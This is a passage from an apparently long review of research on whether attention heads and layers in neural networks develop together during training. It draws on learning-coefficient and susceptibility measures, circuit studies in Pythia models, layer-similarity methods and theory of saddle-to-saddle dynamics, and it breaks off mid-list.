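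The scores between the multigram heads in layers 0 and 1 fell during LM2 and rose together during LM4. All of the layer 0 multigram heads went through this reversal, and over the same period their scores with the induction heads began to fall. So while the induction circuit was forming, the layer 0 multigram heads became less connected to it and more connected to the layer 1 multigram heads.

For any one layer 0 head, the scores with the different layer 1 multigram heads moved almost in parallel. This may partly reflect a change in that one head rather than in the whole layer, because all of these scores contain the same matrix W, and a change in what the head writes can move all of them at once. The reversal shared by the five layer 0 heads is stronger evidence of a coordinated change, because each of those heads has its own W.

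LM4 therefore contains at least two developments, the induction circuit and the multigram circuit. A third involves the current-token head, whose composition with the layer 1 multigram heads rose steeply toward the end of LM4 and fell just as steeply early in LM5. This change crosses the stage boundary at step 17,000. Wang and colleagues do not yet fully understand what the head does.

### A stage that some runs lack

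LM3 is the only one of the five stages in which the whole network's LLC fell, and it fell only slightly. In some of the four runs that Wang and colleagues compared, it did not fall at this point, so those runs had no LM3. But in every run, the rLLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2.

The most likely explanation is that the whole-network curve combines opposite changes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the components' complexities add up, which they generally do not. If the multigram heads lose 5.0 units while everything else gains 3.4, the total falls by 1.6 and the run has an LM3. If everything else gains 5.5, the total rises by 0.5 and the run has no LM3, even though the multigram heads still lose 5.0 units.

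This makes LM3 look more like a period when losses in complexity happened to exceed gains than like a single event. Researchers usually associate LM3 with the formation of previous-token heads, but the fall in complexity that defines the stage seems to come largely from the multigram heads.

Hoogland and colleagues reported that LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five of their runs, which seems to contradict this, possibly because they placed boundaries at plateaus in the LLC, whereas Wang and colleagues described LM3 as the stage in which the LLC falls. A run could have two plateaus with no fall between them. The two studies also estimated the LLC with different settings, which seems to have shifted the boundaries of LM3 in the original run. A stage that can appear or disappear depending on the definition or the settings is weak evidence that the network reorganized.

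The turning point in the multigram heads is a better candidate for a shared change, because it recurred in every run and involves most of the heads. But "after LM2" describes the timing only loosely. Showing that these heads turn at the same moment would require locating each head's turning point in each run and estimating how much sampling noise could move it.

### What develops together according to susceptibilities

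*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studies the same four networks with a different measure, the susceptibility. It describes how a head relates to the prediction of a single token in a particular context, whereas an rLLC describes a head with one number for a whole body of text.

The measurement begins like that of the rLLC, by randomly varying the weights of one head while the others stay fixed. For each variation, the researchers record how much the average loss rises and how the loss on the chosen token changes relative to the average. The susceptibility χ is the covariance of these two quantities, with the sign reversed:

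χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

L is the average loss, ℓ is the loss on the token, and w* is the weights at the checkpoint. If the variations that raise the average loss most also raise this token's loss by more than the average, χ is negative, and the head is said to express the token. If they make the token more likely, χ is positive, and the head is said to suppress it. Up to a constant factor, χ also approximates how fast the head's rLLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context.

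Each token in its context then has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang, Baker and colleagues computed them for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal opinions and emails. They looked for patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, in order. They also drew two-dimensional maps with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep similar points close together.

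#### A shared axis and its decline

At the end of training, one direction accounted for 95.2% of the variation, and along it all the heads tend to express a token together or suppress it together. With 16 heads, a share that large is roughly what we would expect if the susceptibilities of any two heads correlated at 0.95.

The dominance of the shared direction does not coincide with any stage, though it appears at first to be the strongest evidence of unity in the network. The direction already accounted for 98.8% at step 900, when the network had learned little beyond bigrams, and its share fell as the heads specialized. Some tokens may be sensitive to any disturbance, whichever head it comes from. High correlations alone do not show a single cause, as with scores on intelligence tests.

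#### The induction circuit and the spacing tokens

The second direction accounted for only 2.6% of the variation, but it corresponds to a recognizable group of heads. Wang, Baker and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of each layer separately had singled out the previous-token heads and the current-token head in layer 0, and the induction heads in layer 1, in all four runs, although the positions of these heads differed between runs. The result is useful because the method had no information about which heads belonged to the induction circuit.

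The susceptibilities suggest this circuit formed slowly at first and then faster. For tokens that continue a repeated sequence, the susceptibilities began to change slowly around step 2,000 and sped up at some point before step 10,000. The composition scores between previous-token and induction heads also rose gradually from about step 2,000, and their slope changed clearly near the boundary between LM3 and LM4. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second direction's share of the variation among the repeated-sequence tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

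On this evidence, the boundary at step 8,500 marks an acceleration in a process that was already under way.

The maps also show a previously unnoticed group of tokens, which Wang, Baker and colleagues call the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces and similar characters that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces precede them. The researchers suggest that the network has learned to count spaces, and that the structure responsible may be spread over many heads.

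If so, the structure may be an example of a change that involves much of the network rather than a small circuit. But the researchers have not found the mechanism, and they note that the group is probably prominent because of how their tokenizer splits text. The structure also developed differently across runs, with a cluster of spacing tokens separating from the rest during training in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4.

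The four final maps were otherwise very similar, with the same kinds of token in the same regions, even though the heads responsible differed between runs. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall organization depends on the architecture and the data, while chance decides which heads take which role. UMAP can distort large distances, so the shape of a map is weak evidence by itself, but the curves for each kind of token were also similar across runs until they began to fan out.

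### Do circuits in larger models survive when heads swap roles?

The two-layer network was trained on about 5 billion tokens. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They found that heads often lost their roles long after a circuit had formed.

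One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The models solve this with several types of head:

1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
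3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4:6 became a name-mover head after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Head 5:9 was the main successor head in a different task, predicting a later year. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as a number or a weekday. Head 5:9 lost this behavior near the end of training, just as it grew stronger in head 11:0. The model's performance stayed stable through both changes.

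Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the procedure for completing the name had changed along with the heads. For each step, they removed the heads responsible and measured the effect on the answer, as a share of the effect of removing every head that could have influenced that step. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads, which produce the final answer. After the circuit formed, the shares remained stable and did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles.

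The design somewhat favors finding stability, because at each checkpoint the researchers first selected the heads that fitted one of the expected roles and then measured how much those heads mattered. But if the model had switched to a completely different procedure, the heads' shares should have fallen, and they did not. The finding comes from a simple task that small models can solve, and Tigges and colleagues warn that more complex tasks may allow a wider choice of procedures.

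This is close to the weak reading of Piaget's whole structure, in which a stage is a pattern of relations. The relations between the roles persist while the heads that fill those roles change. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a similar result for an earlier period, when a circuit is still forming. The heads ranked most important change, but the relation between the roles stays the same.

#### When does a head count as formed?

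Some attention heads seem to form at fairly regular times. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), heads that attend to the previous token or to their own position formed first in three architectures, and heads that attend to the first token formed last. Judged by attention patterns alone, the heads form in stages.

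The order changes if researchers look at when removing the heads starts to affect the network. In the model OLMo 1B at step 1,000, the heads that would later attend to the first token scored 50 times below the threshold for that type. Yet removing them already lowered accuracy far more than removing comparable heads. In a Pythia model at step 512, heads had the attention pattern but not the function. So a claim that two heads formed together, or that one came first, can depend on whether researchers measure where a head attends or how removing it affects the network.

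#### Changes beneath a stable ability

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They followed one Pythia model with about a billion parameters and ten training runs of a model with 410 million. All learned the task within about the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The larger model answered 99% of the test pairs correctly at that point and 95% at the end of training.

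The circuit changed while performance stayed nearly constant. In the larger model, heads 15:7 and 15:2 initially carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, head 13:7 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. In the ten smaller runs, a few heads also accounted for most of the performance, but in every run the top three heads at the end differed from those at step 2,000.

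Yao and colleagues also tracked neurons, the units inside the multilayer perceptrons. At each checkpoint, they counted how many neurons at the subject's position were needed to account for at least half of the effect. This number generally fell after the models had learned the task, and mostly the same neurons remained important. In two of the ten smaller runs, it later jumped back up when the training loss spiked. A loss spike can disturb many components at once, so changes that happen during one need not depend on one another.

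The clearest case of linked change is in the larger model. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues took the 32 highest-ranked neurons and tested which head each one worked with by blocking its route through a head and measuring how much of its effect disappeared. Early on, the neurons worked mainly through head 15:7. As head 13:7 grew in importance, neurons in earlier layers began to use both heads, and by the end most neurons on either side of 13:7 sent information to it or read from it.

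Neurons in several layers therefore changed which components they interacted with, in the same direction as the main head changed, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit may serve as a scaffold for the later, smaller one. The later circuit would then depend on the earlier one, but they have not tested this, and the same pattern could arise if the neurons and head 13:7 gradually reinforced each other. The shift was gradual and happened after the model had learned the task, so stages defined by the model's ability at the task would not have revealed it.

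## Do the layers of a network change together?

The heads in one layer can develop on different schedules, so a layer doesn't have to change as a unit. But layers do not develop independently, because each layer's input depends on the output of the layers below it. If a training stage reorganizes the whole network, the layers should change over the same training steps. To check this, researchers compare each layer at many checkpoints with the same layer at the end of training to see when it reached its final form.

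### How far is a layer from its final form?

One method compares activations, the numbers a layer produces when the network processes an input. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, did this as follows:

1. Run the same set of inputs through the layer at the checkpoint and at the end of training. Each neuron then has a list of outputs, one per input.
2. In both versions of the layer, keep only the combinations of neurons that account for 99% of the variation. Most of the rest is noise.
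3. Find the combinations in one version that correlate most strongly with combinations in the other.
4. Average these correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation can turn the main activations of one version into those of the other.

The other method compares a layer's weights, written as a vector w, with the final weights w*. It calculates the cosine distance between them, 1 − (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖), which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and about 1 if they are unrelated.

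The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons. At the checkpoint, neuron 1 copies input 1 and neuron 2 copies input 2, but by the end of training they have swapped inputs. The weights have changed from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), so the cosine distance is 1. The activation score is also 1, because both versions pass on the same information. If the next layer has swapped its connections to match, the network's output has not changed.

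A layer's activations depend on its inputs as well as its weights, so they can keep changing after its own weights have settled if a lower layer is still changing.

A layer's activations also depend on the layers below it, so they are a biased way to find out which layers settle first. Suppose that at some checkpoint all layers are equally close to their final weights, and each would produce activations that correlate at 0.95 with its final activations if it received its final inputs. If the errors compound from layer to layer, the correlation is about 0.81 after four layers and 0.54 after twelve. The lower layers would seem to have settled first, although no layer was ahead of the others.

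A high similarity score also doesn't show that training produced the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both networks. The average similarity was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained models. The paper compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model, but its results show that architecture alone can make activations similar. A layer's score at a checkpoint is therefore hard to interpret without its score before training.

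### Do lower layers settle first?

Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. One was a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, and the other was a residual network, which has connections that skip layers. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer at the end. In both networks, layers near the input broadly reached their final form before higher layers, though the very top layers did not follow this order. They also saw the lower layers learn first in a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time.

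They then used the order to save computation. They stopped updating the layers one after another, starting at the bottom, and called this freeze training. In a ten-layer network, for example, layer 3 would stop changing after 30% of the training time. Averaged over ten runs, these networks did somewhat better on new images than networks trained in the usual way.

Freeze training is better evidence than the similarity scores because it tests the weights of the lower layers directly. Regardless of how compounding affected the scores, the lower layers must have been good enough early on for the rest of the network to train on top of them. But the result does not show that the lower layers have to settle before the upper ones can. Showing that would also require freezing the layers from the top down and finding that the network did worse.

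If the whole network reorganized at once, it would be unexpected for the layers to settle in order from the bottom up. Their changes could still depend on one another, though, if upper layers can settle only once their inputs are stable.

### Does this order hold in transformers?

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, compared layers by the features they represent. Their method builds a dictionary of example activations for each layer. It tries to reconstruct each activation in a body of text from a few already in the dictionary. If the reconstruction is too poor, it adds the new activation, labeled with the text and token it came from. The similarity between two versions of a layer is the fraction of all the labels in their dictionaries that appear in both. For example, if there are 500 distinct labels and 300 of them appear in both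 dictionaries, the similarity is 0.6.

This measure recognizes layers better than the older ones. Leask and colleagues took copies of the language model GPT-2 small that had started from different random weights, and tried to match each layer in one copy to the same layer in another. Their measure found the right layer 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for the measure of Raghu and colleagues. So the original evidence for a bottom-up order comes from a fairly imprecise measure, at least when applied to transformers.

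The sharper measure still showed a bottom-up order. In Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, only the first two layers converged to the form they had when training ended, and they did so in the last third of training. The largest of these models has 24 layers, so by this measure most of its layers were still changing when training stopped.

These are also activations, so errors from lower layers may compound too. Weight distances avoid this because they measure each layer separately. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) used them on a three-layer transformer that learned to predict the seemingly random numbers generated by a program. Over 400,000 training steps, the embedding reached a usable form first, and then the three layers above it changed faster.

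The researchers also started a second run from a network that had already learned a smaller version of the generator. Its embedding was usable almost immediately, the deeper layers began to adapt right away, and the period without progress was shorter. This is consistent with the deeper layers depending on the embedding. But the deeper layers had also been trained on the smaller version, so the embedding may not be the only cause. Copying only the embedding into a new network would be a cleaner test.

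The two-layer language model's positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, also took shape early. Hoogland and colleagues found that by step 6,400, near the end of stage LM2, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation between positions, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They think this nearly straight arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once. The previous-token heads formed later, in LM3.

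Researchers can also impose the order in which layers develop. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) multiplied each layer's output by a number that rises from 0 to 1 during early training, more slowly for deeper layers. The deeper layers therefore contribute little until the earlier ones are more stable. The models learned faster and generalized better than models without the delay, so the deeper layers do not need to develop in step with the earlier ones. This doesn't show which order the layers follow in ordinary training.

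The bottom-up order also has limits, because a lower layer can take on a different role long after it first becomes useful. In the two-layer language model, the handling of common phrases moved from heads in layer 0 to heads in layer 1 late in training.

### A collapse that began at the output

Hoogland and colleagues also studied a transformer that changed in the opposite direction. It has 51,717 parameters in two blocks, each with four attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. Its task was linear regression. Each sequence contained up to eight examples of a hidden rule, in which the output was a weighted sum of four input numbers plus noise. The rule differed in every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the examples.

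They trained the network for 500,000 steps and again placed stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC. The LLC fell substantially during LR3 and LR4, whereas in the language model it had fallen only slightly, during LM3.

| Stage | Steps | Behavior | Changes in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples | None reported |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to use the examples | Embeddings begin to collapse near the end; several heads fix on particular positions |
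| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Improves on typical inputs, gets worse on unusually large ones | Most weights in the final normalization and unembedding modules go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | The same trend continues | The collapse extends to earlier normalization modules |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

The unembedding is the last step, which turns the residual stream into a prediction. The residual stream has 64 dimensions in this network, meaning 64 numbers at each position. Before the unembedding, a normalization module rescales these to numbers zᵢ with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies each one by a weight γᵢ and adds a bias βᵢ. The prediction is

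ŷ = Σᵢ Wᵢ(γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ) + b

where Wᵢ are the weights of the unembedding and b is a constant. If γᵢ is zero, the prediction no longer depends on zᵢ. If βᵢ is zero as well, then Wᵢ can take any value without affecting the prediction. During LR3, most of these weights went to zero, and the network came to read its prediction from a handful of dimensions.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC, because it made the output insensitive to many weights. They point out that the argument strictly requires weights of exactly zero, and that there may be other causes. The collapse could also make weight distance a misleading measure of change, since once γᵢ and βᵢ are zero, Wᵢ could keep drifting after the unembedding's predictions had stopped changing.

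The collapse did not move from the output to the input one layer at a time. The network has five normalization modules, one before each of the two attention layers, the two multilayer perceptrons, and the unembedding. In LR4, the collapse was clearest in the module before the first attention layer, the furthest from the unembedding. In the three modules between that one and the final one, the weights mostly shrank without getting so close to zero, and the module before the second multilayer perceptron, right next to the final one, did not collapse.

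The order also depends on whether researchers date a module by its first visible change or by the collapse of its weights. The earlier normalization modules changed first, beginning halfway through LR2, before the unembedding did, but the last normalization module's weights collapsed before theirs.

### Is a change that takes 280,000 steps one stage?

The collapse took 280,000 steps, or 56% of the training run, from the start of LR3 to the end of LR4. One could treat it as a single development because the same kind of change occurred in several modules, the LLC fell throughout, and the model's predictions for unusually large inputs got worse in both stages. Hoogland and colleagues also used no weight decay, so the training program did not push the weights toward zero.

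But by the researchers' own criterion, a plateau in the LLC at step 126,000 divides the period in two. Their results on very large inputs suggest that LR3 may also contain smaller stages. And the final module had largely collapsed before the first one did, whereas in a whole structure no part would reach its final role before the rest.

Dependence between modules would explain the order better. Once the unembedding reads only a few dimensions, writing predictions into the others no longer helps, so weights in earlier modules that serve those dimensions might become free to shrink. If this were the mechanism, we would expect the module nearest the output to collapse next, but it did not.

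The changes could also have a common cause in the learning rate. Unlike the language model, the regression model had a learning-rate schedule. The rate rose steadily until step 250,000, well into stage LR4, and then fell. It was about a sixth of the way up when stage LR3 began and halfway up when LR4 began. A rising learning rate affects every layer, and different modules might collapse at different learning rates. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate, or with the peak at a different step, would show whether the timing of the collapse depends on the schedule.

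The 280,000 steps are therefore best described as one kind of change that happened in different modules at different times. It is reasonable to call them one stage if "stage" means a period with a characteristic trend, but not if it means a single reorganization.

### Two measures that jump together in Pythia-1.4B

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim of a network-wide change. They examined 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a 24-block model, and interpreted its early training as a phase transition, by analogy with sudden changes of state in physics.

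They ran 96 long documents through the model and recorded the residual stream after each block except the last. For each document and block, they calculated two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)  and  d = (tr C)² / tr C²

Here δ is the difference between the average activation of the document's tokens and the average for the other 95 documents, and C is the covariance matrix of the activations within the document. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number u is high when it is easy to tell which document a token came from. The number d is roughly how many directions the tokens vary in. For example, if they vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, d is 36/18 = 2.

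Each document therefore follows a path through a two-dimensional map as it passes from block to block. Song and colleagues had drawn this map using eight trained models from other families and 156 networks with random weights in their blocks. The paths of the trained models entered and stayed in a small central region, which Song and colleagues called the working phase, while most paths of the untrained networks drifted to the sides.

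Two measures then jumped between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia's training:

- The share of deep-layer states in the working phase went from almost zero to the vast majority. A state is the position of one document after one block, and the deep layers are the later half of the measured blocks. This makes 12 blocks and 1,152 states per checkpoint.
- The inertia coefficient, α, fell from about 0.54 to about zero. It measures how far each block continues the movement of the block before it, beyond what the document's position on the map would predict. With α at 0.5, if one block doubles u, the next block tends to multiply it by a further 1.4. With α at zero, only the current position matters.

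The share of states in the working phase could jump without any sudden change in the network. If the states moved gradually in a tight group toward the edge of the phase, nearly all of them would cross it within a short time. The share can also be misleading on its own. Before training, 89% of the deep-layer states were in the working phase, but α was still high, and the paths were only passing through the region. The inertia coefficient is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

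But the two measures are not independent, because both come from the same values of u and d. Song and colleagues also reproduce the fall in α by giving it one value inside the working phase and another outside, then weighting the two values by the share. This adds little, because the same method would work for almost any two quantities that jumped between the same two checkpoints. A third measure, of how quickly the paths of different documents converge, rose from about zero to positive values without a jump. In the deep layers, d fell again late in training, so their geometry kept changing long after step 512.

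Neither jump shows whether the layers changed together, because the share pools 12 blocks and Song and colleagues fitted a single α to all the measured blocks at each checkpoint. The blocks could have changed all at once, or one after another, starting from the bottom or the top.

The checkpoints can't settle this either, because Pythia has none between steps 256 and 512. At about 2 million tokens per step, the model read some 540 million tokens in that interval, about a tenth of what the two-layer language model read in its whole training. Calculating the share separately for each block would show whether all 12 blocks crossed in this interval. Finding the order in which they crossed would require retraining the model and saving more checkpoints.

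## Why would theory expect parts of a network to change at once?

Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to show whether its blocks changed together. In much simpler networks, researchers can calculate when each part changes and work out what would make several parts change at once.

### Two layers that cannot grow alone

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training dynamics of deep linear networks. Such a network only multiplies its input by a series of matrices. Adding layers therefore doesn't let it compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns.

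The simplest case Saxe and colleagues study is a network with two layers of weights. The training data contain patterns that link inputs to outputs, which they call modes. For example, if the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, one mode might link the difference between animals and plants to properties such as moving or having leaves. Each mode has a strength s, which is higher the more strongly its inputs and outputs correlate.

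For one mode, let a be the size of the first layer's weights and b the size of the second's. The network's own strength for the mode is ab, and the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent then gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

Time is measured in units of one divided by the learning rate, so one unit is 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The growth rate of each layer's weight has the other layer's weight as a factor. If b is zero, changing a does not affect the output, so the gradient for a is zero and a does not change.

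The strength u = ab changes at the rate b(da/dt) + a(db/dt), which is (a² + b²)(s − ab). If the two layers start equal, they stay equal, and this becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The mode therefore follows a logistic curve, like an ability that gets no help from other abilities in van der Maas's model of intelligence. But the two layers depend on each other far more than the abilities in that model do. If s is 1 and u starts at 0.001, each weight starts at about 0.03. The mode then reaches half its strength at time 3.45 if both layers train, but only at about 690, or 200 times later, if the second layer stays frozen at its starting value.

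So the layers depend on each other, and learning one mode is a single change in both. This result requires the layers to start small and balanced. The difference a² − b² stays constant during training, so if the first layer (a) starts at 1 and the second (b) at 0.001, they end at about 1.27 and 0.79. Most of the change is then in the second layer, which grows without an initial plateau.

In a deeper linear network, each layer's growth rate is multiplied by the weights of all the other layers. With three layers and the same starting strength of 0.001, the formula of Saxe and colleagues puts the halfway point at about 9.1, compared with 3.45 for two layers. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.0, slightly less than with two layers. Depth therefore makes the wait longer and the change look more sudden by comparison, but all the layers still grow together.

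### Two independent modes that look like one stage

A network usually has several modes to learn. In general they compete, because the gradient pushes different modes toward separate directions in the hidden layer. If they start out in separate directions, they do not affect one another at all, and each reaches half its strength at

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s

where u₀ is the starting strength. The table gives the times for u₀ = 0.001.

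| Strength of the mode in the data | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1.05 | 2.27 | 3.31 | 4.36 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

If the data contain modes with strengths 3 and 1, the network learns 90% of the stronger one before it learns 10% of the weaker one. The loss falls from 5 to about 0.5, levels off, and falls again, so training has two clear stages.

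If two modes have strengths 1.05 and 1, their halfway points are only 0.14 apart, while each mode takes more than 2 to rise from 10% to 90%, so the loss curve shows one drop. But the modes are independent, so if we removed one from the data, the network would learn the other at exactly the same time as before. Their changes coincide only by chance, even though the same model makes two layers change as a unit.

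The learning rate can be a common cause here too, because the number of steps needed to learn any mode is inversely proportional to it.

The exact solution assumes squared error, a very small learning rate, and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly well. A network with a nonlinear function (tanh) in its hidden layer did too, although Saxe and colleagues warned that its match probably depends on the task. Language models meet almost none of these conditions, but the reason for the dependence may carry over. When one layer's output is useful only through another layer, neither has much of a gradient until the other has grown.

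### Does a stage involve a whole layer or one head?

The point where a and b are both zero is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if both weights grow together. Training slows near such a point, which produces a plateau in the loss, and speeds up as the network moves away. If the network passes several saddle points in a row, the loss falls in steps, a pattern researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

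Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where these points come from. A narrow network's best solution is also a point of zero gradient in a wider network, for instance when the extra units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads) have zero weights. A network with 25 heads can therefore pause at the best solution for one head, then at the best solution for two, and so on.

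The type of network determines what changes between two pauses. In a two-layer linear network, each new mode grows across all the hidden neurons at once. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax (the function that turns a head's scores into shares of attention), one head grows at a time. This happens because a head multiplies three sets of its own weights, so when its weights are small, they grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. If the growth rate were proportional to size, the second head would be at 0.9.

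So two networks can have similar loss curves, with the same plateaus and drops, even though at each drop one changes throughout a layer and the other changes in a single head. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same order in another simplified attention model, where one head learns while the others stay almost unchanged.

If several modes in the data are equally strong, a linear network learns them all in one jump. Linear attention still learns them in separate steps, though closer together, because its heads start at different sizes. Adding heads narrows the gaps between their starting sizes and shortens the plateaus. In a model with many heads, some could therefore develop at nearly the same time just because they started at nearly the same size.

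Some tasks force several changes to happen together. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023) defines the "leap" of a task, which is large when several inputs are useful only in combination. For example, if the output is the product of three inputs, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it. The paper conjectures that learning time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, a task with a leap of 3 would take about 100 times as long to learn as one with a leap of 2. A long plateau followed by a joint change may therefore reflect a task that has no useful intermediate step.

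Zhang and colleagues expect saddle-to-saddle dynamics only when the weights start small or already close to a simple solution, since large random weights shorten or remove the plateaus. Two-layer tanh networks probably don't follow the pattern in general. Zhang and colleagues analyze how training moves between saddles only for two-layer networks, and they leave open which layers of a deep network gain units at each step.

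*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) gives a partial answer for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It studies how these networks leave the first saddle. Along the best escape route, the strongest direction in layer ℓ is larger than any other by a factor of at least ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. This minimum factor grows with depth, so the layers need not change in the same way even if they all leave the saddle together.

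### The training algorithm as a common driver

Muon is a newer alternative to gradient descent that developers have used for models such as DeepSeek-V4. It makes the update to each weight matrix about the same size in every direction. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), this removes the order in which gradient descent learns.

In an analysis of a simplified version of Muon without momentum, each mode's weights in a two-layer linear network grow at a constant speed, regardless of the mode's strength. The mode's learned strength u is therefore about t² at time t, until the mode is complete. Modes with strengths 1 and 3 grow at the same time, but the weaker one finishes first, at a time of about 1 rather than 1.7 in the algorithm's units. In linear attention, the simplified algorithm trains all the heads at once, whereas gradient descent trains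 them one by one.

Another of their experiments shows that parts can change together without forming a common structure. The network had seven input sources and seven output sources that shared one hidden layer. Each input source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task was always the same mapping from numbers to outputs. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output sources. Gradient descent on small batches and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but the network trained with gradient descent learned a shared representation that worked for all 49 pairs, while the one trained with Muon memorized the pairs it had seen.

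Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention, where the version trained with full Muon did not extend what it had learned to related data. The training algorithm may therefore explain why heads in a large model develop at the same time, so their timing alone doesn't show that they belong together. Developing one after another doesn't show that heads are separate either, since the order may come from gradient descent's tendency to learn strong patterns first.

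### Heads that start alike and then divide the work

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) keeps it and simplifies the rest of the model. Each input is a sequence of random tokens, one of which also contains a signal. A single attention layer has to find that token and return it. Each head has one vector that determines where it attends, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

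In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random between sequences. The constant part pushes every head the same way, so the heads first learn it together. The flipping part pushes a head in opposite directions on different sequences, and these pushes cancel until the head happens to align slightly with one of them. With 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to align with the constant part at a time of about 1 but did not separate along the flipping part until about 10.

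After that, some heads specialize in one sign and some in the other. The heads affect one another at this stage because the layer averages their outputs and performs best when they divide evenly between the signs. In simulations, heads that started with the wrong sign sometimes switched later. When the signal varies along several directions, the network learns them in order from strongest to weakest. It learns two equally strong directions at the same time.

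Heads in this model usually share directions. With F directions, the heads spread over the 2^F combinations of signs, so four heads can cover two directions. Many heads therefore change each time the network learns a new direction. The architecture explains why this differs from linear attention, where one head changes at each step.

In this model, heads can change together because the constant part of the signal drives them all, because the even division of heads makes them depend on one another, or because equally strong directions make separate changes coincide. The early phase also loosely resembles that of the two-layer language model, whose heads had similar rLLC curves before they separated. However, the model of Sagitova and colleagues has only one attention layer, so it cannot form an induction circuit, and it omits the matrices that let each head write something different to the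 residual stream.

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) studied another one-layer model, which must solve several regression tasks from examples. During a slow warm-up, while the loss barely falls, each head gradually specializes in one task, so the heads begin to divide the tasks before the loss curve shows any stage boundary.

### Plateaus at simpler solutions

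Models with two attention layers come closer to the induction circuit. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a task in which every sequence follows its own random rule. If the next token depends on the previous two, the best strategy is to find earlier places where the same two tokens occurred and count what followed. A simpler strategy matches only the last token, and an even simpler one counts how often each token has occurred.

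They proved that the weights that carry out the simpler strategies are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes. There are two reasons:

- Given the tokens that the network uses, its predictions are already as good as they can be, so adjusting the parts already in use doesn't help.
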